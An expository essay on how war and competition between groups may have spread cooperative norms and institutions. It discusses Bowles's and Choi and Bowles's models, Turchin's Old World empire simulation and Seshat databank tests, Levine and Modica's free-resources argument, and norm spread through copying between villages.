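For FST, Bowles used 0.076, the median of 13 estimates from recent hunter-gatherers. Foragers seldom wiped each other out, so he estimated k indirectly. Five foraging peoples had gained or lost an average of 16% of their territory every 25 years. He calculated that changes on this scale affect group size about as much as one fight every seven generations in which the losing group is wiped out, even without counting deaths in battle.

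The pooling share t stands for what Bowles calls reproductive levelling, which includes food sharing, monogamy and collective restraint of would-be chiefs. If two-thirds of everything is pooled, an altruist who gives up three units ends up only one unit behind the neighbours. Among the Ache of Paraguay, about three-quarters of the food a forager brings in goes to people outside the immediate family, and Bowles used two-thirds as a cautious estimate. With a at ½, the formula gives a sustainable sacrifice of 1.2% without pooling and 3.5% with it. In groups of 32 adults, where altruists get a noticeable share of the benefits, it rises to about 5%.

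In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) left out levelling and looked more closely at war deaths. He excluded peoples who farmed, herded or hunted on horseback, and counted ambushes and revenge killings between groups as war. War accounted for an average of 14% of deaths across fifteen archaeological and eight ethnographic samples, ranging from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a cemetery in Nubia. It accounted for less than 1% of male deaths in twentieth-century Europe and the United States.

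For three peoples of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, he could combine these death rates with a genetic FST of 0.04 from the same region. He set *a* at 2, and the last column of the table shows how far the results fall if *a* is ½.

| People | War deaths | Sustainable cost, groups of 26 adults | Sustainable cost, very large groups | Very large groups, a = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 21% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 1.7% |
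| Tiwi | 10% | 6.4% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

A cost of 3% is substantial, since without competition between groups it would cut a trait from 90% of a group to 10% in about 150 generations. On Bowles's figures, even the relatively peaceful Anbara fought enough to offset a cost of almost that size. But he acknowledges that *a* cannot be measured for hunter-gatherers, and the sustainable cost is proportional to it. He used values of ½ and 1 in 2006, and the rule for winning wars in the 2003 simulation amounts to ½.

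War should favour costly norms more strongly than costly genes. Replacing the Arnhem Land FST with the 0.087 to 0.215 that Handley and Mathew measured between Kenyan ethnic groups makes the sustainable cost in very large groups 2.3 to 6.6 times as high. This applies only if children learn the norm from their parents. If people copy whoever is doing better, a costly norm can lose ground every year instead of every generation, and wars are too rare to make up the loss. The 2003 simulation needed punishment for this reason.

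### Warlike altruists and peaceful egoists

The models so far take the frequency of war as given. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, make it depend on people's traits. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Each altruist gives up 0.01 to provide a benefit of 0.02, which is shared among all 26 adults in the group. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups, and parochial people do not. Only parochial altruists fight. Other parochial people help to provoke hostility but will not risk their lives for the group.

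In each generation every group meets one of the other 19. The chance that the meeting turns hostile is 1 minus the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members, which is 19% if both groups are 90% tolerant and 75% if both are 50% tolerant. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the gap between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, so evenly matched groups do not go to war. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If one side wins, the losers suffer further deaths in proportion to the gap. At a gap of 20 percentage points, half of those who remain die. The winners' children settle the vacant places. A quarter of each new generation also moves to another group.

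Over thousands of generations, the simulated population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruists, about 15% are parochial, and 4% are both. In this state, 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% of people are altruists and about 85% are parochial. Two-thirds are parochial altruists, three-quarters of meetings are hostile, and 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation. That is about a quarter of the rate Bowles estimated for real foragers, so the result does not depend on extreme violence.

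Mixed populations do not last because each trait does well only when the other is common. Where few people are parochial, wars are rare, so altruists lose by helping their group and have no victories to make up for it. Where few are altruists, parochial people give up the gains from trade and start conflicts that few will fight in. In either case, both traits decline and the population moves towards the peaceful state. If both are common enough, groups with many parochial altruists keep beating groups with fewer, and both traits spread. Chance sometimes makes them common enough for this to begin, and the rest of the change can take less than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars are most frequent during this transition, when 40–70% of people are parochial altruists. They become less frequent once nearly every group consists mostly of parochial altruists, because the groups are then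 more evenly matched.

When groups in the model are at peace, tolerant people are mostly selfish. This is partly because the model, like Bowles's 2006 model, assumes that groups can grow only by conquest, so a peaceful group whose members help one another gains no advantage over a peaceful group whose members do not. Choi and Bowles left out growth through emigration to isolate the effect of war. If the model included it, tolerant altruists might do better.

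### How long does it take?

A trait that helps groups win wars spreads only as fast as other groups lose them. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated that rate from ethnographers' records of New Guinea, where small groups fought often and no state had yet stopped them. A defeated group usually broke up and its survivors went to live with relatives and friends elsewhere, so its norms could disappear even though most of its people were still alive. In four regions, between 8% and 18% of groups disappeared in each 25-year generation. In another region the estimate was 10–31%, but it came from one extinction in ten years and depends on how many groups there were at the start.

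Soltis and colleagues concluded that a norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A rough calculation gives the same answer. Suppose 10% of groups without the norm disappear each generation and groups with it never do. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it then grows by a ninth each generation, and the norm needs about 42 generations, or a little over 1,000 years, to go from 10% of groups to 90%. If 18% disappear each generation, it needs about 550 years. Real norms would usually take longer, since groups with a useful norm sometimes lose too.

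The rate of war in the 2003 simulation is consistent with these records. If a round is a year, a group has about a 17% chance of losing a war and disappearing within 25 years, which is near the top of the usual New Guinea range. At this rate, war between small groups could have shaped tribal institutions over a millennium, but changes in norms that take only a few decades must have another cause, such as copying.

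### How much did early foragers fight?

Researchers disagree about whether the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago, was violent enough for these models to apply. Those who think war is ancient point to chimpanzees, which kill members of neighbouring groups. Those who think it is recent point to cooperation between groups and to bonobos, among which observers have not recorded such killings.

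Bowles acknowledges many of the weaknesses in the data. Mobile foragers often did not bury their dead, so cemeteries over-represent settled people. Archaeologists may be more eager to publish a skeleton with an arrowhead in it than one without, and they can't always tell war from murder within the group. Other errors lead to underestimates. Skeletons are often badly incomplete, and many wounds would leave no trace on them, since fewer than a third of the arrow wounds that US Army surgeons treated during the Indian Wars involved bone.

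Ten of the 15 archaeological samples are also less than 8,500 years old, so they date from well after the Pleistocene. The other five average 18%, or 11.5% without the Nubian cemetery. So few sites are not enough to establish how people lived across several continents for a hundred thousand years.

Bowles also offers indirect evidence. Human numbers barely grew during the 100,000 years before 20,000 years ago, although foragers at peace can increase by more than 2% a year, so something must have killed a great many people. Average temperatures sometimes shifted by as much as 8°C within two centuries, and among recent foragers, natural disasters and shortages strongly predict war. But droughts and famines could have held numbers down without fighting.

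The death rate matters less for one important behaviour, willingness to fight, than the dispute suggests. Bowles imagines a warrior who has a one-in-five chance of dying in a war that his group wins, while those who stay at home survive. If the group loses, everyone dies. The warrior's lifetime cost of fighting is therefore a fifth of the war death rate, or 2.8% when war causes 14% of deaths. The sustainable cost is also proportional to the death rate, so the rate cancels out. On the Arnhem Land figures, willingness to fight spreads if a is above 1.2 in very large groups, or above about 0.6 in groups of 26, whether wars are common or rare. More excavation would not show whether a is that high, because a can't be measured from skeletons. The death rate matters more for sacrifices that people also make in peacetime, such as sharing food in a bad year, since their cost does not fall when wars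 become rarer.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that the models are needed for the Pleistocene. He argues that cooperation benefited the individual foragers who took part, and that conflict between communities became important mainly in the Holocene, as societies grew larger and more unequal. Bowles (2012), in *Warriors, Levelers, and the Role of Conflict in Human Social Evolution*, concedes that war is neither sufficient nor necessary for altruism to evolve. Groups of cooperators would also have survived climatic shocks better. He thinks human cooperativeness could have evolved without war, but doubts that it did.

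Sterelny's objection is about how humans first became cooperative. It is weaker against the claim that war spreads particular norms among people who already cooperate. The relevant evidence for that claim is recent, and the New Guinea groups did lose wars and disappear.

### Do altruism and hostility go together?

Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic reading of Choi and Bowles's model implausible. A cultural reading, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations, is still open, and the paper tests it in five studies with 1,121 people. To measure altruism, the researchers asked participants to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group. To measure parochialism, they asked participants to divide money between a member of their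 own group and a member of a rival group, keeping nothing for themselves. Earlier researchers had inferred hostility from how generous people were to each group, which makes a wholly selfish person look unprejudiced because they give nothing to either.

In the four German and American studies, more altruistic people were also fairer to the rival group, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. The most common combination, found in 43% of measurements, was generosity with no preference for one's own side. Only 14% combined generosity with a mild preference for it. These results do not refute the model of parochial altruism, though they seem unfavourable to it. Choi and Bowles's model does not assume that individuals tend to inherit altruism and parochialism together. It predicts that both traits will be common in populations with a history of war and rare in peaceful ones, so comparing populations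 would be a better test.

Böhm and colleagues made such a comparison among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who regularly fight neighbouring peoples. They compared 61 people living near the border with hostile groups to 50 living several days' walk away. In the previous six months, 54% of the border group and 16% of the others had been involved in violent conflict. The border group was more altruistic, as the model predicts, but no more parochial. Almost everyone in both places mildly favoured the Nyangatom over the enemy, so there was little variation in parochialism to explain. People who are already generous may be more willing to live or fight near the border.

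The last study had the opposite result. Researchers asked 236 Americans about the pair of opposing groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, that they thought were most in conflict, and about the pair they thought were least in conflict. Participants were slightly more parochial in the high-conflict pair, by 0.14 standard deviations, and no more altruistic. The same person could therefore be hostile to one group and fair to another, whereas people in Choi and Bowles's model are parochial towards either everyone or no one.

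Two further studies examined whether altruists will hurt outsiders to help their group. Among 193 fans of the rival football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, altruism and parochialism each predicted how much money people gave up to benefit their own side and harm the other. But these fans could not help their side without harming the other. In the second study, 425 American partisans had that option, and the slope relating altruism to contributions was about four times as steep for peaceful contributions as for harmful ones. Altruists can serve in a war, but this suggests that many would rather help their group in other ways when they can.

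### Which norms gain from war?

Solidarity spreads in all three models, but only to the extent that it helps groups win contests. A norm of feeding the hungry spreads if it gives the group more or healthier fighters, or makes members more willing to stand by one another. A norm of abandoning people who can't fight would also spread in these models if it won more wars.

Punishment spreads with solidarity because it makes solidarity easy to maintain. Some laboratory evidence suggests that rivalry between groups encourages punishment. In the Dutch experiment described earlier, Rebers and Koopmans found that students punished free-riders more when their group was competing with another, but punished contributors no more than usual. Punishers can also enforce other customs, which spread if their group wins.

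Levelling inside the group spreads because it protects people who make sacrifices. Bowles reports that when simulations did not allow such practices to evolve, selection produced a self-interested species under nearly all plausible conditions. Levelling does not extend to outsiders.

Hostility to outsiders has weaker support. In Choi and Bowles's model it spreads together with altruism, and they cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave more to members of their own language group and punished outsiders more harshly for mistreating its members. But hostility makes it harder for a group to trade, share risks or make alliances, and the model also allows a lasting peaceful state in which tolerant people prosper. War most directly rewards readiness to fight when fighting comes, which people can have without disliking their neighbours.

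All of these results concern groups of similar size and organisation. Forager bands had both solidarity and levelling, but Bowles notes that hierarchical farming states later decimated them.

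## What does war between states favour?

Defeated groups in New Guinea usually scattered, but farmers who lose to a neighbouring state mostly stay where their fields are. *The Origins of States*, a survey of theories, includes Robert Carneiro's 1970 proposal that groups fought over scarce farmland and the losers submitted because the land beyond it offered them too little. The winner of such a war gains taxpayers and soldiers as well as land, and can grow until its rulers have to hold together a population in which most people will never meet.

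Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, has argued for some twenty years that war between states spread the norms and institutions that solve this problem. He calls them ultrasocial traits, which benefit a large society as a whole but put the smaller units within it at a disadvantage. One example is generalised trust, a readiness to trust and help people outside one's own ethnic group. It helps an empire of many peoples run better, but a group that helps only its own, like an ethnic mafia, can exploit groups that trust everybody. Others include professional bureaucracies, China's system for educating its mandarins, and religions that admit people of any origin. In Choi and Bowles's model, war between small groups can reward hostility to outsiders, whereas an empire needs former outsiders to cooperate.

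In *Multilevel Selection II*, Turchin describes the forces that pull a large state apart. A duke would rather spend his province's taxes himself than send them to the king, and he dislikes taking orders from the capital. The king can crush one rebellious duke but not all of them at once. Large states, however, tend to beat small ones, other things being equal. This is the same conflict as in the two villages, with provinces in place of villagers and states in place of villages. Turchin calls the theory cultural multilevel selection.

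His main example is France. Charlemagne's empire broke up in the ninth century into France, Germany and Lotharingia. France then broke into duchies and the duchies into counties, and some counties broke into territories each controlled from a single castle. The Capetian kings rebuilt the country from the bottom, starting with the castles around Paris.

### A simulation of Old World empires

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, simulated this idea in Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They divided the map into squares of 100 by 100 km. Only squares with farming take part, and each begins as an independent state. Two lists of ones and zeros record which ultrasocial traits and which military technologies each square's community has.

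Ultrasocial traits appear and disappear at random, but a community is much more likely to lose one than to gain one. If nothing else happened, the share of possible traits present would settle at

μ₀₁ / (μ₀₁ + μ₁₀)

where μ₀₁ is the yearly chance of gaining a missing trait and μ₁₀ the chance of losing one. If losses are twenty times as likely as gains, this is 1/21, or just under 5%. The lopsided odds stand in for everything that tempts dukes to secede. The simulation contains no individuals who pay the costs.

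Each year, every square on a border gets a chance to attack a neighbour, and coastal squares can also attack across the sea. A state's power is

1 + βUS

where S is the number of squares it holds, U is the average number of ultrasocial traits per square, and β sets how much the traits matter. U times S is simply the state's total number of traits, so ten squares with two traits each are as strong as four squares with five each. A defender in the mountains gets a bonus that grows with altitude. An attacker that is no stronger than the defender always fails. A stronger one succeeds with probability

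(attacker's power − defender's power) / (attacker's power + defender's power)

Suppose β is 1 and a state with 20 traits in total attacks one with 5. Their powers are 21 and 6, so the attack succeeds 15 times in 27, or 56% of the time. If mountains add 4 to the defender's power, the chance of success falls to 35%.

The winner annexes the square it attacked. The conquered community may then also exchange its whole list of ultrasocial traits for the victor's. The researchers call this ethnocide, and they include under it religious conversion, assimilation, the replacement of the educated elite, and expulsion or massacre. Its probability is

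ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min)M − γ₁E

where M is the share of military technologies the attacking square has, E is the altitude of the conquered square, and γ₁ sets how much altitude protects its culture. ε_min and ε_max are the probabilities on flat land when the attacker has none of the technologies and all of them. The conquered community copies the victor's zeros as well as its ones, so copying in itself does not favour ultrasocial traits. They spread because states that have more of them win more often.

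The military technologies in the model represent chariots, mounted archery, heavy cavalry and similar inventions. They start in the squares that border the Eurasian steppe, where horse-riding nomads lived, then spread from neighbour to neighbour and are never lost. Their only effect is to make losers more likely to adopt the winners' institutions, and they don't help either side win battles.

Any state can fall apart into its original squares. The yearly chance of this rises with the state's size and falls with its average number of ultrasocial traits. Conquest therefore makes a state both stronger and less stable, and only a state with many of the traits can stay large for long.

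### How well it fits

To test the simulation, the researchers used historical atlases to map, century by century, every state larger than about 100,000 km². They counted how often each of 2,647 farming squares lay inside such a state during each of three thousand-year eras, which gave 7,941 numbers to predict. They compared these counts with the average of 20 simulated histories.

| Version of the simulation | Share of variance explained |
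|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
| Altitude has no effect | 48% |
| Military technology has no effect on copying | 16% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |

The full model explains 56%, 65% and 47% of the variance in the three eras taken separately. In the model, large states appear first in Mesopotamia, Egypt and northern China, then around the Mediterranean and in India and southern China, and last in places such as northern Europe, Japan and sub-Saharan Africa, much as they did in reality. The 65% figure depends on choosing the model's twelve parameters well, but only four of them matter much, and a broad range of values still explains about half the variance.

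This is strong evidence that large states spread outwards from the steppe frontier. In a separate regression, distance from the steppe was the best predictor of how often a square belonged to a large state, and together with altitude and the age of farming there it explained 42% of the variance. But the steppe's location and the spread of farming are inputs to the simulation, and they account for some of its success.

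The evidence about norms is more indirect, because the atlases record territory and don't measure trust or the quality of officials. Every version in the table includes ultrasocial traits, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model without them would do. Horses might have produced empires simply by letting armies and messengers travel further. James Bennett's 2022 simulation also reproduced the pattern of Old World states with few parameters. The historian Scheidel (2026) notes in *Toward a New Universal History?* that it included almost no cultural detail beyond the difference between farmers and herders. Several mechanisms may therefore be able to produce much the same pattern of states.

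### Seventeen explanations compared

Theories about the rise of states existed before there was a database to test them, so Turchin and others built Seshat: Global History Databank, which records the features of past societies in a standard form. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues used it in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) to compare 17 possible causes across 373 societies between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The societies come from 35 areas in ten world regions, and the team chose areas in each region where complex societies arose early, late and in between.

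The team measured three outcomes: a society's scale (its population, territory and largest settlement), its levels of hierarchy, and the sophistication of its government. They predicted each outcome from its own value and the possible causes a century earlier. A possible cause counts only if it helps to predict the later outcome. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of predictors and ranked them by a score that penalises unnecessary ones.

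| Type of explanation | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Yields; years since farming began | Selected for all three outcomes |
| External war | Variety of weapons and armour; iron and cavalry | Selected for all three outcomes; iron and cavalry had the strongest support |
| Public services and economy | Public works, irrigation, cities, markets, money, information systems | Only information systems appeared, weakly |
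| Size | Population, territory | Not selected |
| Internal conflict | Social classes, length of the hierarchy, cereal crops | Classes and cereals appeared weakly, cereals with a negative effect |
| Religion | Moralising gods, human sacrifice | Both appeared weakly, moralising gods with a negative effect |

The best combination of farming with public services and economic development scored 23 to 63 points worse than the farming-and-war model, depending on the outcome. A gap of 10 leaves a model with essentially no support. The best models explain 89–92% of the variance, partly because a large state in one century is usually still large in the next. Without the terms for past values, they explain 58–71%. The variety of weapons and armour clearly predicted hierarchy and government, but its effect on scale was not statistically significant.

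The fitted equation for scale is

next century's scale = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

Scale is logarithmic, so one unit is a tenfold difference. Yield is in tonnes per hectare, and the last variable goes from 0 to 2 when iron and cavalry both arrive. Their arrival adds 0.32 to scale within a century, which roughly doubles a society's size, and growth then continues towards a new ceiling. With a yield of 1.5 tonnes and 3,000 years of farming, the ceiling rises from about 4.9 to 6.2, a roughly twentyfold increase in size. A society achieves about 70% of that rise, measured on the logarithmic scale, in four centuries. These figures are rough because the published coefficients have only one or two significant digits.

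Historically, states also grew larger after new military technologies appeared. Bronze weapons spread from about 3000 BCE, and the first states of more than 100,000 km² followed, in Mesopotamia and Egypt. An Egyptian empire of more than a million km² came after chariots. Empires of over three million km² appeared in the main regions of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry reached them. The largest empires then stayed near that size for almost two thousand years, until gunpowder.

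Turchin (2025), in *The Great Holocene Transformation*, uses these results in a general account of the last 10,000 years, in which competition between societies pushed them to grow and to develop institutions for cooperating in ever larger numbers. His 2026 chapter, *Multilevel Selection in Cultural Macroevolution*, concludes that the theory's major predictions have substantial empirical support. He also considers the rise of states a major evolutionary transition, like the appearance of multicellular life. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that the theory of how cells became organisms does not apply to societies, because they typically do not reproduce as units. This objection does not undermine the argument from war, since war can spread institutions whenever the winners' institutions replace the losers'.

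### Can the databank bear the weight?

Seshat's worst failure was a 2019 paper in *Nature*, in which Whitehouse and other builders of the databank reported that complex societies came before moralising gods, who punish people for wronging one another. Beheim and colleagues showed that most of the relevant data points were missing, and that Whitehouse's team had recorded the gaps as evidence that such gods were absent. The result reversed when Beheim and colleagues used only the observed data or filled the gaps with standard methods. Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) recount the critique and retraction in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field Turchin founded.

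Beliefs leave few traces before writing, so if large states are the first to write things down, their gods will seem to arrive after the states do, even if people worshipped them earlier. In a later analysis, the Seshat researchers concluded that war between groups and the availability of resources played a major role in the rise of both complex societies and moralising religions, according to a summary by the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna.

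The 2022 test handled missing data better, filling each gap many times with different plausible values so that the results reflected the uncertainty. Weapons also leave better archaeological evidence than beliefs do. But large literate states leave fuller records of nearly everything, including their armies and officials, and no method of filling gaps removes that bias entirely. Seshat's compilers acknowledge that its societies tend to be larger and more politically complex than those in comparable databases.

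A second worry is that large states may have produced better weapons, rather than better weapons producing large states. However, *Rise of the war machines*, another Seshat study, found that world population, connections between regions, ironworking and horse riding predicted changes in military technology, while the size and government of individual states played no major role. The best example is cavalry, which was invented only once, by stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas, so no empire can have caused it. Empires such as China had great trouble getting enough horses.

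That rules out reverse causation for cavalry, but not a shared cause. Places on the main routes across Eurasia received horses, traders, scripts and religions early. Iron made better ploughs as well as better swords, as the 2022 paper acknowledges, so the strongest predictor in the test is partly a measure of farming.

Cases where new weapons arrived suddenly from outside are more convincing evidence that military technology produces larger states. Four or more chiefdoms ruled the Hawaiian islands when Captain Cook's expedition landed in 1778. Soon after Western weapons became available, one ruler, Kamehameha I, used them to unite the whole archipelago. Hawaii supports cultural group selection less well, since Kamehameha seems to have needed guns more than new norms. The lag of three or four centuries between cavalry and the largest Eurasian empires fits a slow evolution of institutions better.

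The Inca fit this pattern badly because they built the only very large empire in the Americas before Columbus, and did so without cavalry or iron. Turchin and his co-authors point out that the Andes had llamas to carry loads, whereas the Aztecs, who moved everything on foot, controlled less than 30,000 km². Scheidel replies that llamas do little to explain such a large and diverse empire, and he accuses the 2022 paper of glossing over the problem. The 2013 simulation can't settle this because it covers only the Old World.

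Many historians doubt this approach. Some argue that a few variables leave out the details that explain events, or that coincidence plays too large a part for regularities to emerge. Most historians ignore the work. Scheidel, who would like them to engage with it, checked the 20 most recent citations of the 2013 simulation and found only one history dissertation and one archaeology paper among them. He has often heard colleagues say "we don't do this" about much more modest generalisations. Their indifference also harms the databank, because specialists in each society are best placed to catch its errors.

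Gary Feinman and Nikolay Kradin, both co-authors of the 2022 test, raised criticisms of Turchin's book in 2026 reviews for the journal *Cliodynamics*. Feinman argued that Seshat's measures of government and inequality may hide important differences in how societies distributed power. Kradin (2026), in *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory*, compared Turchin's conclusions with other databases and found that the data, despite their limitations, support a complex and variable picture of how states formed.

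### Resources for war

A state can win wars while treating its people badly. In *Anti-Malthus* (2013), the economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica argue that when societies expand through conflict, the institutions that survive are those that produce the most "free resources". These are the output left over after subsistence, the incentives that keep people working, transfers, and the elite's consumption. Societies can use free resources in conflict, so in the long run those with more of them gain land.

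An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from prosperity and population. Every society in it has the same amount of land, and amounts are per person except in the population column and the last column.

| Society | People | Output | Subsistence and incentives | Elite consumption | Total free resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 1 million | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 million |
| Crowded | 4 million | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
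| Heavily taxed | 2 million | 8 | 5 | 0 | 6 million |
| Heavily taxed, lavish court | 2 million | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 million |

The heavily taxed society without a lavish court wins. Its people live much worse than those of the comfortable society, but better than those of the crowded one, which has twice the population and no surplus. On this account, war constrains rulers as well as subjects, because a court that spends the surplus on itself loses to one that spends it on soldiers. Ordinary people benefit to the extent that feeding and rewarding them raises output by more than it uses up.

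In a companion paper, *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (2013), Levine and Modica show that conflict tends to end with one dominant society when outside powers have little influence. In their example, this society has inefficiently high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. Their *Survival of the Weakest* (2022) assumes that extractive societies, which exploit their people, beat inclusive ones in a direct fight. In this model, conflict can still end in one extractive power, a balance of power between extractive societies, or a balance of power between inclusive ones. Levine and Modica think that the last was best for innovation, and that cannon made it possible in Europe while the Mongol invasion pushed China towards a single extractive power.

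Two events are little evidence for a claim about so much history, and nobody has tested it as thoroughly as the Seshat team tested its 17 explanations. The models' assumptions are still useful to compare with Turchin's. Levine and Modica count the resources a society can spend on conflict and largely set aside the difficulty of stopping provinces from leaving, which is central to Turchin's theory. In both accounts, the welfare of the population matters only through its effect on strength.

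### Prosocial norms, coercive ones or both

According to the summary of Turchin's 2025 book, competition between societies led both to oppression and inequality within them and to institutions and ideologies that promote prosocial behaviour and improve welfare. Kradin likewise describes the state as both constructive and coercive.

The simulation cannot distinguish a granary that feeds a province through a famine from a network of informers that catches its rebels, because it represents an ultrasocial trait only as a 1 in a list. Both would have the same effect if they made the state stronger and less likely to split. The examples given, such as trust and education, make the traits sound kinder than the model requires.

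In the 2022 test, iron and cavalry were followed by more levels of hierarchy and more sophisticated government. Public works did not predict later growth, although the researchers suggest that they help to maintain it. Social classes and human sacrifice, which two theories treat as tools of elite control, had no significant effect either. This evidence suggests that war favours organisation, but a chain of command can be used to deliver relief or to collect tribute. If Feinman is right about the measures of inequality, the databank is poorly suited to finding out how often it was used for each.

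Turchin's argument about dukes suggests how cooperation and coercion could spread together. A king loses if the provinces rise in a general revolt, so he needs the willing cooperation of people who have their own soldiers and revenue. He has less reason to seek the consent of peasants who can neither fight back nor leave. In a 2026 article on the definition of society, Turchin says that states persist by maintaining cooperation, particularly among elites. This suggests that war between states would favour trust and loyalty among the people whose help wins wars, and allow or favour coercion of everyone else. The first group would grow when rulers came to depend on mass armies or on taxes that people could easily evade. That prediction follows from Turchin's argument, but none of these models tests it.

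Coercion also has drawbacks that limit how far it can spread. Guards and garrisons use up resources that could go to the frontier, and people who work only under threat may produce less. A newly conquered province that resents its ruler may also rebel at his first defeat.

War may fail to strengthen cooperation in some places. In the *Cliodynamics* issue that reviewed Turchin's book, the economist Oded Galor argues that conflict helped to build large-scale cooperation only where people already had traits that supported it, such as those encouraged by some ways of making a living. Elsewhere, he argues, it deepened divisions and made societies more fragile. If he is right, comparing only successful empires will overstate how much war contributed to their cohesion, because it leaves out the societies that war broke apart.

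Larger and better-organised societies do not seem to have treated their wartime enemies differently from other societies. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, used ethnographic and historical accounts of 73 societies to record which kinds of enemy they targeted or killed. She found little or no evidence that indiscriminate killing varied with population, levels of government or centralisation, and it was not strongly related to formal military organisation or territorial expansion. People in large states had to get along with many more strangers at home, but this sample gives little sign that doing so changed which enemies they killed.

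## What spreads when people copy or join more successful groups?

In Turchin's simulation, a conquered community took on the victor's institutions. People also take on other groups' norms by choice. Some notice that outsiders are doing better and imitate them, which theorists call payoff-biased imitation. Others move to the better-off group and live by its rules, which is payoff-biased migration. Neither requires a war, so imitation and migration are the best hope that competition between groups favours norms people are glad to live under. They may also matter more today. Hawks, in *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?*, quotes a 2008 essay in which Richerson and Boyd say they believe immigration now causes far more cultural evolution than conquest.

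### From one village to the next

Everyone in a village shares the common benefit g of a better norm, whether or not they follow it, so g gives nobody a reason to switch if villagers compare themselves only with each other. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) models people who sometimes compare themselves with members of neighbouring groups. If the neighbours have g and the villagers do not, the difference gives the villagers a reason to copy the neighbours' norm.

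In the version that Boyd and colleagues used later, a person who looks at someone else adopts that person's norm with probability ½[1 + β × (the other's payoff − one's own)], where β sets how much payoffs matter. Suppose everyone next door holds norm 1, and a share m of the people whom villagers look at live there. When a share x of the village holds norm 1, the norm gains ground if

m[1 + β(w₁ − w₀)] / 2 > (1 − m)βs x(x̃ − x)

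Here w₁ is the payoff of people in the neighbouring group, w₀ is the payoff of villagers who hold norm 0, x̃ is the tipping point, and s sets how steeply norm 1's advantage grows with its share. The left side is the pull of the successful neighbours. The right side is the loss while norm 1 is rare, when its few followers see other villagers doing better. This loss is greatest when x is about half of x̃, where it equals (1 − m)βs x̃²/4. Contact has to outweigh this maximum loss for the norm to reach the tipping point, after which it spreads by its own advantage. Halving the tipping point reduces the maximum loss by three-quarters.

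The norm must also benefit its followers once it is common. Boyd and colleagues point out that purely altruistic behaviour cannot spread in this model, because it is not favoured within any group.

Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 5*, a tutorial, simulates a similar model with these payoffs:

| | Partner follows the new norm | Partner follows the old norm |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the new norm | 3 | 0.5 |
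| Follows the old norm | 2 | 1 |

If a share p of the village follows the new norm, its followers get an average payoff of 0.5 + 2.5p and everyone else gets 1 + p, so the two are equal when p is one third. In a single village, the new norm took over every time it started at 40% and almost never when it started at 30% or less. The tutorial then sets up two villages, one starting at 60% and the other at 10%. Without contact, the new norm takes over the first village and dies out in the second, where people end up with a payoff of 1 instead of 3. The norm still failed to spread to the second village when 1% of the people whom villagers looked at lived in the other village. At 2%, its share rose and fell for a while before it took over.

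The payoffs explain the difference. With 1% contact, the new norm settles at about 4% of the poorer village and would have to reach about 29% to keep spreading on its own. With 2% contact, it settles near 10% and has to reach only 23%, which can happen by chance in a small village. Above roughly 2.4% contact, it spreads without needing a chance increase. But a village surrounded by followers of the old norm would lose the new one if more than about a quarter of the people its members looked at were outsiders.

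With this copying rule, how easily people can adopt a norm affects its spread far more than how much good it does. The new norm needs 2.4% contact to spread. That rises only to 2.8% if the norm brings no common benefit, and falls only to 2.1% if the benefit is four times as large. But if the disadvantage of following the norm among people who don't increases from 0.5 to 2, the tipping point moves from one third to two thirds and the contact needed rises to about 18%.

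### How fast, and in what combinations

Boyd and Richerson say that copying spreads a better norm from a single group "fairly quickly". If each person in the tutorial's poorer village looks at one other person a year, and one time in twenty that person is from the richer village, the new norm would go from nobody to 90% of the poorer village in about 26 years. Soltis and colleagues estimated that a norm would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread through group extinction in New Guinea.

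The comparison is a little unfair, because 26 years is the time for one village. In a row of villages where each copies only its neighbor, the norm would advance by roughly one village per generation, so it would take several centuries to spread through twenty villages. Copying is much faster when many groups can see the same successful one, or when people compare themselves with others more often than once a year.

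Whom people observe also matters because contact spread across many villages leaves little with the successful one. If fifty villages are all equally in touch and only one has the better norm, that village supplies one in 49 of the outsiders people see. When 5% of the people they see are outsiders, only about 0.1% come from the successful village, far too few to make anyone switch. This is why the better norm did not spread beyond its home group when Boyd and colleagues let people copy strangers from anywhere.

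Copying can also combine good norms that began in different groups. Suppose one village has found a fair way to share irrigation water and another has found a way to end feuds. If norms spread only when one group replaces another, the losing group's norm may well disappear. With copying, a village between them can adopt both norms, and its neighbours can then copy both, much as sexual reproduction combines useful mutations from different family lines.

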